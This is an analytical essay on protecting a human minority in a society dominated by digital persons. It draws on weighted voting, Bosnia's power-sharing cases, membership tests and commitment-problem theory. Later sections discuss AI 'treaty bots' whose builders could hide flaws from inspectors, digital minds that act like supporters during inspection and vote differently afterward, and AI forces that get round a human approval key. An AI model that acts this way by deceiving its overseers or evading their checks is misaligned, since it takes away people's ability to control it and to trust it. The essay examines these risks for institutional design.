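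She favored remedies that leave every voter with the same number of votes. Under cumulative voting, each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can give all of them to one candidate. A group that votes together is sure to win one of a legislature's N seats if it makes up more than 1/(N + 1) of the voters. Humans would be one voter in 1,001, so they would need a legislature of at least 1,001 seats to be sure of winning one.

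Taking turns in proportion to numbers would not help humans much either, because they would get their way on only one question in a thousand. The complaint of a permanent minority is a good reason to ensure that humans prevail on a few questions that matter most to them, but a weaker reason to give them 30% of the votes on every question. Any equally small group of digital persons that always lost could make the same complaint.

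Theorists who defend special representation usually have disadvantaged groups in mind. Melissa Williams's *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998) focuses on groups such as women and African Americans, whose history of exclusion gives them reason to distrust representatives from outside the group. An argument based on past exclusion would not cover humans, who would have held all the power until recently and in that respect would be more like white Rhodesians.

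Jane Mansbridge's reasons fit humans better. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), she argues that a group may need representatives from among its own members when distrust makes communication difficult, or when parties have not yet formed positions on new issues. Digital legislators who wished humans no harm might still not think of what a power cut during a heat wave would do to elderly humans.

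Will Kymlicka argues in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that a group's claim to extra seats because of disadvantage should end when the disadvantage does. But he thinks a self-governing people can claim seats in the central institutions that have the power to interfere with its self-government, whether or not it has suffered oppression. A human territory could make this second claim. Neither Mansbridge's argument nor Kymlicka's implies a particular number of seats, and a handful of human members might be enough to explain what humans needed.

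### John Stuart Mill's extra votes

John Stuart Mill is the best-known defender of unequal votes. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested one vote for an unskilled laborer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a member of a learned profession. He believed everyone should have some say, but that educated people were more likely to judge well. Belgium later gave some men two or three votes, based partly on property and education, and abandoned the system in 1919.

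In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill set two limits on giving educated people extra votes. They must not have enough to outvote everyone else, and even the poorest person should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination. Giving humans 30% of the votes would meet the first limit but not the second, because no digital person could earn a human's weight by passing an examination.

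Mill's reason for extra votes would also count against humans if digital persons were better informed. If each digital person had six votes and each human had one, the 8 billion humans would hold less than 0.02% of all votes.

### Rules that humans would accept for themselves

Giving each kind of mind a fixed voting weight would probably fail Shulman and Bostrom's test of whether people would accept the same rule for humans, because it would penalize a digital person who had never made a copy. A rule that anyone who makes a copy must share a vote with it is more likely to pass.

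Vote-sharing could even produce the same ratio. Suppose no human had made a copy, and an average of 430 digital persons shared each digital vote. The 8 trillion digital persons would then have about 18.6 billion votes, and the 8 billion humans would have 30% of the total.

The average digital person would have no more influence than under the fixed ratio, but the reason would be fairer, because a voter's weight would depend on how much copying had taken place and not on what their mind ran on. A digital person who had never copied would keep a full vote, and a human who learned to copy would have to share one. But most copies would have had no say in that copying, and the rule would not guarantee humans any particular share of the vote. If only ten digital persons shared each vote, humans would have about 1% of the total.

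Vote-sharing is easier to defend in some cases because it can be unclear how many persons a group of copies contains. If 430 copies merged their memories every night, they might reasonably count as one person with one vote. But each would have a good claim to its own vote if they had lived apart for ten years and no longer agreed about much.

### Unequal votes as insurance

Shulman and Bostrom also defend some human privileges as a compromise between moral views. They think each side might consider the bargain that leaves humans 0.01% of the world's resources nearly as good as taking everything, so people who are unsure which moral view is right, or which side will end up with power, have a reason to support it. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in this position to other minorities that are expensive to protect, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

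The comparison with the royal family supports a guaranteed income better than extra votes. The family receives public money, but by convention its senior members don't vote. On this argument, humans should have extra votes only to protect their share of resources, and only as many as that requires. If independent courts or a narrow veto could protect a human stipend equally well, it would be hard to justify weighting human votes 430 to one on every law.

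Emma's makers could offer a similar excuse, claiming that mistreating her prevents something worse, such as humans losing control of their future. Bradley and Saad are skeptical. They argue that people have committed many atrocities against outsiders in the name of protecting their own group, so anyone who makes such a claim has a great deal to prove.

They also doubt that a benefit can cancel a wrong. In an example they borrow from Eric Schwitzgebel, someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't excuse the theft by having supported her pay raise. By the same reasoning, humans could not justify unequal votes merely on the grounds that digital persons would receive 99.99% of the world's resources.

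The insurance argument is most convincing when a mistake would be irreversible. Digital persons who lost a vote on building new data centers could try again the following year, but humans who lost their food supply could not. That would justify giving human votes extra weight on questions of survival. Digital persons facing deletion without a backup could ask for the same protection.

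## What happens to people who fit none of the fixed groups?

If humans had extra votes, reserved seats or a veto, the law would have to define who counts as human, and some people would not fit the definition. Bosnia and Herzegovina has had a similar problem since 1995, because its constitution reserves the highest offices for three named peoples.

### Bosnia's constitution

The Dayton Agreement, which ended nearly four years of war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, included a constitution that names Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats as "constituent peoples". Everyone else belongs to the "Others", including Jews, Roma and other minorities, as well as people of mixed parentage who don't identify with any one group. According to 2013 census figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), 50% of the population were Bosniaks, 31% Serbs, 15% Croats and just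 under 4% Others.

Bosnia and Herzegovina has two largely self-governing parts, the mostly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mostly Serb Republika Srpska. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat to the three-member presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The upper house, the House of Peoples, has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. The lower house is open to everyone, but both houses must approve every law.

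The Others have no members in the House of Peoples, the upper house, so they can't use its veto. Any three of a people's five members there can declare that a bill threatens their people's vital interests, and the bill then needs a majority of the voting members from each people. If another people's members object to the declaration, a joint commission has five days to settle the matter before it goes to the Constitutional Court, which reviews only whether the correct procedure was followed.

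The rules also exclude some members of the three peoples because of where they live. A Serb in the Federation can't run for the presidency, and neither can a Bosniak or Croat in Republika Srpska. Based on census figures, about 390,000 people, or 11% of the population, belong to a group that can't run for the presidency where they live.

### The Strasbourg cases

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, wanted to run for Bosnia's presidency and its House of Peoples. According to the Human Rights House Foundation, the election commission confirmed to Finci in writing in January 2007 that his Jewish origin made him ineligible. In December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favor, by 14 votes to 3 on the House of Peoples and 16 to 1 on the presidency. The majority accepted that Bosnia might still need power-sharing, but held that a state can share power without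 completely excluding everyone outside the main groups. Judge Giovanni Bonello, who dissented on both points, thought the court should not disturb a settlement that had ended a war.

Azra Zornić refused to declare any ethnicity and described herself simply as a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2014 the court held that this should not bar her from running for office, whatever her reasons.

Ilijaz Pilav did belong to a constituent people, but he could not run for the presidency as a Bosniak living in Srebrenica, in Republika Srpska. The government argued that he could run if he moved to the Federation. In 2016 the court unanimously found that the rule discriminated against him.

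Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser in Sarajevo, challenged the system as a voter rather than as a candidate. He complained that the ethnic and residence rules kept him from voting for the people he preferred. A chamber of seven judges agreed with him by six to one in August 2023, but the Grand Chamber dismissed the case in June 2025.

One was his conduct. He had made offensive accusations against the court's then president, and the judges found that he had given them deceptive information about his ethnicity. Sarajevo City Council's website had listed him as a Croat. The council removed the entry at his request, and six days later he sent the court a printout of the page with the ethnicity field blank.

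The other reason was that he did not qualify as a victim. The European Court of Human Rights' *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) explains that his claims aimed to change the country's constitutional structure rather than vindicate his own rights.

Lawyers disagree about how far this decision reaches. In Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025), Joseph Marko, who had represented Kovačević, warned that it could in effect overrule the earlier judgments. Igor Popović replied in Verfassungsblog's *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (2025) that Marko had overlooked why the court declared the case inadmissible. The decision's full text, published that October, supports Popović on candidates, because it explicitly distinguishes Kovačević's complaint from Sejdić and Finci's. But it will now be much harder for voters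 to bring a case.

### What Bosnia has changed

Bosnia has not amended the rules the court condemned in 2009. It held its fifth general election since that ruling on 4 October 2026. In ODIHR's *Genuine competition in Bosnia and Herzegovina’s elections in fragmented political environment* (2026), international election observers found that discriminatory restrictions based on ethnicity and residence still applied.

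Kovačević ran for the Croat seat on the presidency. Only people who declare themselves Bosniaks, Croats or Serbs can run (ODIHR, 2026), so he must have declared himself a Croat. With more than 95% of the votes counted, he had 30.5% and Darijana Filipović of the HDZ, the main Croat nationalist party, had 46.5%, according to ABC Color's *OSCE* (2026).

A government working group was supposed to propose amendments by February 2026 but had not finished by October. Justice minister Davor Bunoza, who leads the group, told Faktor that it had two conflicting proposals, one based on equal citizenship and the other on the constituent peoples, and that he thought an agreement was unlikely (*Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao*).

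The Others depend on the parties that benefit from the present rules to change those rules. Humans should therefore make sure from the start that people outside the human register can run for every shared office, because those on the register may never agree to let them run.

### Should the law name the groups?

McGarry and O'Leary distinguish corporate power-sharing, in which the law names the protected groups, from liberal power-sharing, which protects whichever groups win enough votes. They prefer the liberal kind because people can change how they identify and still be represented. Bosnia's presidency is corporate. Northern Ireland combines the two. Parties receive most ministries according to how many seats they hold, but cross-community votes depend on whether members have registered as unionist or nationalist.

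Timofey Agarin and Allison McCulloch (2020), in *How power-sharing includes and excludes non-dominant groups*, describe how power-sharing rules that bring the main rivals into government tend to exclude people who belong to neither side. Liberal rules reduce this exclusion, since nobody has to join a named group to run for office, but small groups may still win too few votes to benefit.

A tiny human minority would be one of those small groups. A threshold low enough to give humans a veto would also give one to many digital parties. Humans would therefore probably need corporate rules, which require a test of who belongs to the group.

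### How four places decide who belongs

Lebanese children normally take their father's sect, and religious law governs marriage. Since 2009 people have been able to ask the state to delete their sect from their registry entry. Kholoud Succarieh and Nidal Darwish did so and married in a civil ceremony, which the interior ministry registered in 2013. Later ministers refused to register similar marriages, so couples who want a civil marriage usually go abroad, often to Cyprus. People who have their sect deleted also weaken their claim to the seats and posts that Lebanon reserves for sects.

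In South Tyrol, residents declare whether they belong to the German, Italian or Ladin language group. Since 1991 they have also been able to declare themselves "other", but they must then attach themselves to one of the three groups to compete for jobs under the quotas. This lets people record how they see themselves without losing access to public posts. Alexander Langer, a Green politician who rejected the whole system, still refused to declare and so could not run for mayor of Bolzano in 1995.

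Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly who register as "other" have a full vote on ordinary questions. In a cross-community vote, their votes count toward the total but not toward the required share of unionists or nationalists. In November 2001 three members of the Alliance Party temporarily registered as unionists so that the Assembly could re-elect David Trimble as first minister. Members can now change their registration during a term only if they also change party.

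Finland's Sámi electoral roll combines self-declaration with ancestry. Under a 1995 law, applicants had to consider themselves Sámi and meet one of three conditions:

- They, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language.
- They descended from someone whom old land, tax or population registers listed as a Lapp, an older term for the Sámi.
- They had a parent who had been eligible for the roll.

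Finland's Sámi Parliament feared that people with only a distant Sámi ancestor would gain control of its elections. In 2015 the country's Supreme Administrative Court ordered it to add 93 people it had rejected to its electoral roll. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded in 2019 that the court's approach had violated the rights of the Sámi, partly because it undermined their say over who belonged to their people. In 2025 the national parliament removed the rule that let people qualify to vote through an ancestor listed in old registers.

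The dispute over the 93 people lasted for years, although they were less than 2% of the roll. A single uploaded human could create a much larger group of applicants in an afternoon.

### Who would count as human?

An emulation of a human, often called an upload, may remember being born, going to school and voting. A composite might have a living body and a mind that runs partly on a computer. Each could have a serious claim to be human, but a simple test would probably misclassify at least one of them.

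| Test | Whom it wrongly excludes | Whom it wrongly admits |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: a living human body | Uploads who were citizens all their lives | An AI that has taken control of a human body |
| Descent from human parents | A human grown from synthetic DNA | Every copy of an upload |
| Self-declaration | People who refuse to declare | Any digital person who wants to influence the human seats |
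| Acceptance by registered humans | Uploads or dissidents whom the majority dislikes | Digital allies of the largest human party |

Enhanced humans would show how arbitrary the biological line could be. In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, Blodgett-Ford (2021) expects moderately enhanced people to face much the same discrimination as other voters do now. But she thinks people with extreme enhancements could lose the vote because others doubt that they are human. She also warns that if enhancement became normal, unenhanced people might lose the vote instead.

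Suppose doctors treat a woman's brain disease by replacing 1% of her brain with computer hardware each year. If the law requires at least half of a person's brain to be biological, she loses her place on the human register in the fifty-first year, though that year's operation is no different from the others. A test based on having a living body would keep her on the register, since she would still need food, air and a warm home.

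Descent has an ugly history as a test for voting. Blodgett-Ford notes that after the Civil War, some US states imposed literacy tests but exempted descendants of men who could vote before 1867, which kept Black Americans from voting without mentioning race. She adds that technology might make ancestry changeable, but thinks it could still matter to a group with a shared identity, such as an indigenous tribe, that wants to govern itself.

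Different protections could use different membership tests. A guaranteed food supply exists because human bodies need food, so a biological test would be fair to uploads, who don't eat. Human schools and cultural institutions have a weaker reason to exclude an upload who grew up as a human. They could require applicants to declare themselves members of the group and be accepted by it, and let them appeal unfair rejections to a court.

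### A thousand copies on the human register

Suppose Ana, a registered human, uploads her mind at 70 and her body dies. The upload makes a thousand copies of itself, and all 1,001 minds apply to vote in a human constituency where 600 votes decided the last election.

A biological test would reject every digital copy of a former human voter, even though each copy remembers voting in the human group for 50 years. Self-declaration would admit them all, and so would a descent test, because each can name the same human parents. If the copies then voted together, they could reverse the result. A membership panel could admit just one copy, but it would struggle to explain to the others why their claims were weaker. *Strange Intelligence* makes a similar point about Shriya, an AI person who duplicates herself. If the first Shriya deserves rights, the second seems to deserve them too, and perhaps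 half of the first one's money.

The register could instead give one place to each person born human, who would keep it after uploading. Ana's 1,001 successors would share her place and its single vote, so copying could never increase the number of votes on the human register. They would also be on the general register, where the ordinary rules for copies would apply.

The same rule would help with minds that merge and divide. If Ana's upload merged with an AI and the result split in two, the two new minds would share one human place. But if two registered humans merged, the law would have to either give the merged mind two votes or cancel one of their votes.

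Sharing a place on the register would become less fair as the copies became more different from one another. A few of them could join as individuals each year, with a cap low enough to keep uploads from dominating the register.

### Minorities among humans

Humans would also disagree with one another about religion, money and whether to admit uploads. After Bosnia's 2022 election, the HDZ held three of the five Croat seats in the House of Peoples and the Serb party SNSD held three of the five Serb seats, so either party could trigger its people's veto alone. If humans had 34 seats and a simple majority of their members could use the human veto, a party with 18 seats could block laws that the other 16 human members wanted.

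Electing the human members by proportional representation would help represent smaller human groups, and a higher veto threshold would make it harder for one party to misuse the veto. Neither rule would protect a small religious community from other humans. If human institutions ran schools or family courts, the community's members would need rights enforceable against those institutions.

People would also need to be able to leave the human register without losing their vote or access to the courts. Lebanese couples can remove their sect from their official records, but Lebanon still has no civil marriage law under which they could marry.

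## What stops a majority from removing the protection later?

Even a fair test of who counts as human would be of little use if the digital majority could repeal the protections a few years later. The majority might agree to a stipend or reserved seats while humans still controlled the legislature and the police, then abolish these protections once it controlled both. This could happen even if the leaders who made the agreement were sincere, because their successors would not have made the promise themselves.

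### Why a weakening group may fight early

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that because war is costly, there should usually be a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. He found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach it. They may have private information about their own strength and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain.

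Fearon applied the second reason to ethnic war in a model he wrote in 1993 and published in 1998. In the model, a minority lives in a new state where the majority will soon control a strong army. The majority promises to treat the minority well, but nothing will hold it to that promise later. The minority may therefore fight while it still has a chance, although both groups would prefer a fair settlement that lasted. Fearon's main example was the Serbs of Croatia, about 12% of the population, who took up arms as Croatia was becoming independent in 1991.

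Suppose humans and digital persons share an income of 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, humans have a 60% chance of taking all 1,000, and the war costs each side 100. Humans can expect 500 from fighting and digital persons 300, so both would be better off with any lasting deal that gave humans between 500 and 700.

Now suppose the digital population is growing so fast that the humans' chance of winning will fall to 5% after one year. A war over the remaining 900 would then bring them 45 on average, less than the war would cost, so they would have to accept whatever they were offered, even nothing. The most they can count on from peace is all of the first year's income, 100, while they can expect 500 if they fight at once.

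A deal would be possible if the humans' chance of winning fell more slowly, by two percentage points a year. Fighting in the second year would still be worth 422, so digital persons could make waiting as good as fighting by paying humans 78 in the first year and less in each later year. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) accordingly links war to large and rapid shifts in power. A population that doubles every few months could shift power very rapidly.

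A promise is especially hard to believe when the side making it is only temporarily weak. Fearon (2004) argues that a government in temporary trouble may offer rebels in a region more autonomy, but the rebels know the trouble will pass. Digital persons would be in the government's position if they negotiated before they had the vote.

Fearon's data on 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 fit this argument. He estimates that wars between a regional minority and settlers from the country's dominant group lasted about 30 years on average, compared with about ten for wars with none of the features he studied. A government can't easily promise to keep settlers out forever. But these wars also tended to be small, so governments may simply have found them too expensive to finish.

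*Enforcing Alone* points out that a minority may doubt a stronger group's guarantee of its property rights even where relations have never turned violent. Humans who doubted such a guarantee from digital minds might act early by banning new digital minds or switching off existing ones. If those minds were persons, switching them off could amount to mass killing.

The theory should not persuade humans to do this. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) points out that peace between ethnic groups is far more common than large-scale violence. *Containing Fear* (Lake and Rothchild, 1996) adds that competing interests are not enough to cause a war, as the peaceful breakup of Czechoslovakia showed. Lake and Rothchild think the danger comes when groups fear for their future and no longer trust the state to protect them.

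Fighting may not solve the problem either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory doesn't explain how a war would remove the shift in power that caused it. Humans who won a war would face the same danger as soon as somebody began copying digital minds again. Croatia's Serbs held a large part of the country for four years, but in 1995 the Croatian army retook most of it and most of the Serbs there fled.

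### When does a majority have reasons to keep the rules?

Fearon's model treats the majority as a single actor. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast considers a majority that can split. He imagines a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. The ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, but will lose power if both resist. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance fails if only one group tries it. A constitution helps if it leads both groups to agree on which acts to resist, so that each can expect the other to join in.

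Suppose the government wants to confiscate human property and needs the support of emulations. An emulation would gain 1 unit from its share of the property, but would lose 20 if the government later confiscated the emulation's own property. It has a reason to resist if it thinks the first seizure raises the risk of the second by more than five percentage points. It is more likely to think so if the same rule protects everyone's property.

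This helps humans less than it helps the two groups in Weingast's model, each of which is large enough to bring down the ruler with the other's help. If only one person in a thousand were human, human resistance would hardly matter, so humans would depend on digital persons who had something to lose.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski explains in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that parties that lose elections usually obey the winners because they expect to do better by competing again than by trying to overthrow the system. Winners respect the losers' rights partly because they may lose next time. Neither side would have these incentives if humans were a permanent minority facing a united digital majority, because the same side would win every election.

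The amount at stake also matters. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975. This may be because people who live comfortably have less to gain from seizing power. Digital workers who earned only their running costs would not live comfortably. But if humans held 0.01% of all resources, taking it all would make everyone else only about 0.01% richer, a small reward for breaking a constitution that also protects them.

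These accounts help explain some of the earlier cases. Many states benefit from Article V's guarantee of equal Senate seats, whereas hardly anyone outside Zimbabwe's white minority lost anything when its reserved seats expired.

### How long constitutions last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). They estimated that a constitution could expect to last only about 19 years. Coups, lost wars and changes of regime shortened that time, but drafting also made a difference. Constitutions lasted longer if they had these features:

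- Many groups took part in writing them and had a stake in enforcing them.
- They were detailed, which makes it easier to agree on what counts as a breach.
- They were reasonably easy to amend, so governments could adapt them instead of replacing them.

Countries that are already stable may find it easier to write such constitutions, so drafters elsewhere can't be sure of the same benefit. Still, the finding about amendment is a problem for humans, because a majority that cannot lawfully change a constitution has more reason to discard it, along with every human protection in it. It would be safer to entrench a short list of human guarantees and leave the rest easy to amend.

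A protection can also end long before the constitution that contains it. Zimbabwe abolished its reserved white seats about 26 years before its independence constitution, by then amended many times, was replaced in 2013. Åland's autonomy, by contrast, survived when Finland replaced its constitution in 2000.

### Upheavals at digital speed

Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars, revolutions and expropriations could keep happening at historical intervals, but on the timescale of digital minds. To live a normal lifespan, a human would then have to survive an implausibly large number of them. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

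A small yearly risk of losing a protection becomes a large one when events speed up. A protection with a 2% chance of ending each year has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years (0.98^30). If ten years' worth of events happen in every calendar year, the protection must last through 300 years' worth of events in that time, and its chance falls to about 0.23% (0.98^300). The table also shows a protection with a quarter of the 2% yearly risk.

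| Pace of events | Chance of lasting 30 calendar years at 2% risk | Chance at 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 55% | 86% |
| Twice as fast | 30% | 74% |
| Five times as fast | 5% | 47% |
| Ten times as fast | 0.23% | 22% |

Even 2% a year is optimistic compared with the record of national constitutions. They last 19 years on average, which implies a risk of about 5% a year if the risk stays constant, and so about a 20% chance of lasting 30 years at human pace. At a thousand times that pace, for a protection to have a 90% chance of lasting through an 80-year human life, its risk would have to be less than one in 750,000 per experienced year.

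Politics would probably not speed up as much as thought. Digital persons could debate a revolution in an afternoon but would still need time to build power stations or move physical weapons. The risk might also fall as a constitution grew older and more people came to rely on it. But cyberattacks and financial crises could happen much faster than physical wars, so a protection that depends on everyone having months to respond might fail.

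The constitution could require two votes, held a year apart, on any change that reduced human protections. This would give humans time to find allies. But a year would seem very long to fast digital minds, so the majority would be tempted to get around the procedure, as India's government did with Article 370.

### Machines that enforce a treaty

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI might make institutions stable enough if ordinary ones can't be. Their "treaty bots" would be AI systems designed to enforce a treaty, a constitution or the rights of a minority. Exact copies could replace one another indefinitely, so the commitment would not have to weaken from one generation of officials to the next. Many agreements would require treaty bots at least as intelligent as humans, because the bots might have to judge, for example, whether an energy law had in effect cut payments to humans.

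Both sides would first have to trust the system. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways to build that trust, but both could fail if digital persons understood the technology much better than humans did.

In the first, the two sides build the treaty bot together and make sure both can understand it. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Suppose digital engineers plant ten flaws, and human inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each one. The inspectors have only a 35% chance of finding all ten, and a single remaining flaw could disable the guarantee.

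In the second, humans design the treaty bot and digital persons inspect it. The stronger side then can't plant anything during the design, but humans must be able to build a good enough system. They would probably have to build it early, while they were still competent engineers compared with digital minds, but digital minds created ten years later might easily outwit it.

Humans could hire digital experts to check the work. Bostrom and Shulman think people might reach agreement through chains of trust, in which each person relies on an authority who can verify a system. The experts' checks would help if several experts with different makers and opposing interests reached the same conclusion, but not if they were all copies of one mind.

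A treaty bot would also need a way to enforce its rulings, or the majority could ignore them. If it controlled weapons or the power supply, it would become a ruler that neither side could remove, and a mistake in its design might be permanent. Exact copies would have the same weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one could work on all. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn against making too many permanent choices early.

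A more modest use would be inspection. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that could examine a private computer, report any crime and then discard its other memories of the visit. Such inspectors could look for illegal copying or a hidden army without exposing everyone's private business. Humans and digital persons would still have to decide what to do about a violation, but both sides would find it harder to deny that one had happened.

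### Is it legitimate to create voters who favor humans?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives and want to uphold the settlement, including when they design the next generation.

For this to work, the wish would have to survive copying, retraining and political argument, and the minds that had it would have to remain the majority. Suppose supporters make up 90% of digital minds and double in number every four months, while opponents double every three months. Supporters would fall below two-thirds of the digital population after about 26 months and below half after about 38. The state would therefore have to regulate reproduction as well as motives.

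Humans might not be able to tell whether the wish was real. A digital mind could act like a supporter during inspection and vote differently later, or its maker could change its values in an update. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a saved earlier version of a mind review and veto changes to its values. That would protect supporters against tampering, but it could also stop them from changing their minds for good reasons.

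Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to design a mind's preferences so precisely that its consent is assured. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to have particular political loyalties, even if the children grew up happy with them. Shulman and Bostrom see two possible differences in the digital case, though they don't claim to have settled the question. Parents can leave a child's natural inclinations alone, but a programmer may have to choose some set of motives. An engineered human might also have deeper desires that conflict with the engineered loyalties, whereas a digital mind could perhaps be free of that conflict.

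Their first point shows that designers can't avoid influencing a digital mind, but not that they may influence it in any direction they like. Parents can't avoid influencing their children either, but most people would still think it wrong to make a child unable to question the family's privileges.

Bostrom and Shulman also argue that informed consent may fail to protect digital minds when someone has engineered that consent. If a company designs workers who agree to terrible conditions, their agreement is poor evidence that the conditions are fair. Likewise, if humans create a billion minds that will always vote for a human stipend, the vote can't show that the stipend is just.

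A bigger objection is that humans would be manufacturing voters, the practice that made digital electorates dangerous. If humans may do this to protect their stipend, a corporation could claim the same right to cut its taxes. A law against mass-producing supporters would have to apply to humans too.

Teaching digital minds a general respect for promises and for everyone's basic rights is easier to defend. Human schools try to teach something similar, and digital minds would benefit from it too. For the teaching to be legitimate, they should be able to question it, criticize the settlement that protects humans and campaign to change that settlement. This freedom would make their support less reliable but more meaningful.

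### Who would control the security forces?

Voters' support alone could not protect the settlement from a small group with an army. Bostrom and Shulman think AI police and military forces should exist only under the joint control of several parts of society, with safeguards against a coup. Major operations might require approval from both humans and digital persons.

The human key would have to be more than a formality. If a human took ten minutes to consider an order, a mind running a thousand times faster would experience the delay as almost a week. During an attack, digital commanders would press humans to approve orders in advance, and the humans would soon sign plans they did not understand. Someone might also persuade or deceive the human keyholder, or change the software so it no longer checked for the second key.

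Joint control can also fail when a force needs to act. If both keys are needed, humans can stop an attack on themselves, but digital persons can prevent a rescue by withholding their key. Letting either side order defensive action alone would solve that problem, but each side might then call its own attack defensive. Physical limits would be more dependable than human approval of every order. For example, human towns could have water supply controls that no outside computer can reach, and human engineers on site who know how to run them.

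Digital persons would also have reasons to want shared security. An invader who kills a human population destroys much of what it produces, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who hacked or replaced a digital population could leave the computers intact and take over their output. Digital persons might therefore accept strong limits on any one group's control of the security forces, because they could be the next target.

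Outside help is harder to rely on. Cyprus's guarantors had their own aims, and Lake and Rothchild warn that an intervention may be worse than none if the parties expect it to end soon.

### What could humans still withhold?

Humans would have more influence if they owned something digital persons needed, such as land, power stations or the computers themselves. The property would have to be hard to replace and hard to seize. Humans might be unable to withhold it if they didn't know how to operate it. For example, a human company could own a power station on paper while digital engineers ran it.

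Human ownership could also lose its importance without any confiscation. Suppose humans own 10% of the economy and their assets grow by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy doubles every year. After ten years humans would be nearly 58 times richer, but they would own only about 0.6% of the economy. Bostrom and Shulman expect most future resources to lie in outer space, where present property and territorial arrangements offer no stable framework. A society that reached those resources first could become far more powerful than one that stayed on Earth.

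Shares in a fund that invests in the whole economy would keep up with growth better than a fixed list of human assets. But shareholders need courts to enforce their claims, so they also need some digital persons to want those courts to stay independent.

Older digital minds might be humans' best allies. Like humans, they would be slower and less productive than the newest models, and they could lose their computers to minds that made better use of the hardware. A rule against taking someone's means of survival just to use them more efficiently would protect both groups. The newest minds might support it too if they expected to be obsolete within a year.

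That would not work with minds that didn't care about being replaced. Bostrom and Shulman describe groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common goal, and such a member might happily give its computer to a better version. Emulations would probably be more dependable allies, since they would start with the human wish to stay alive.
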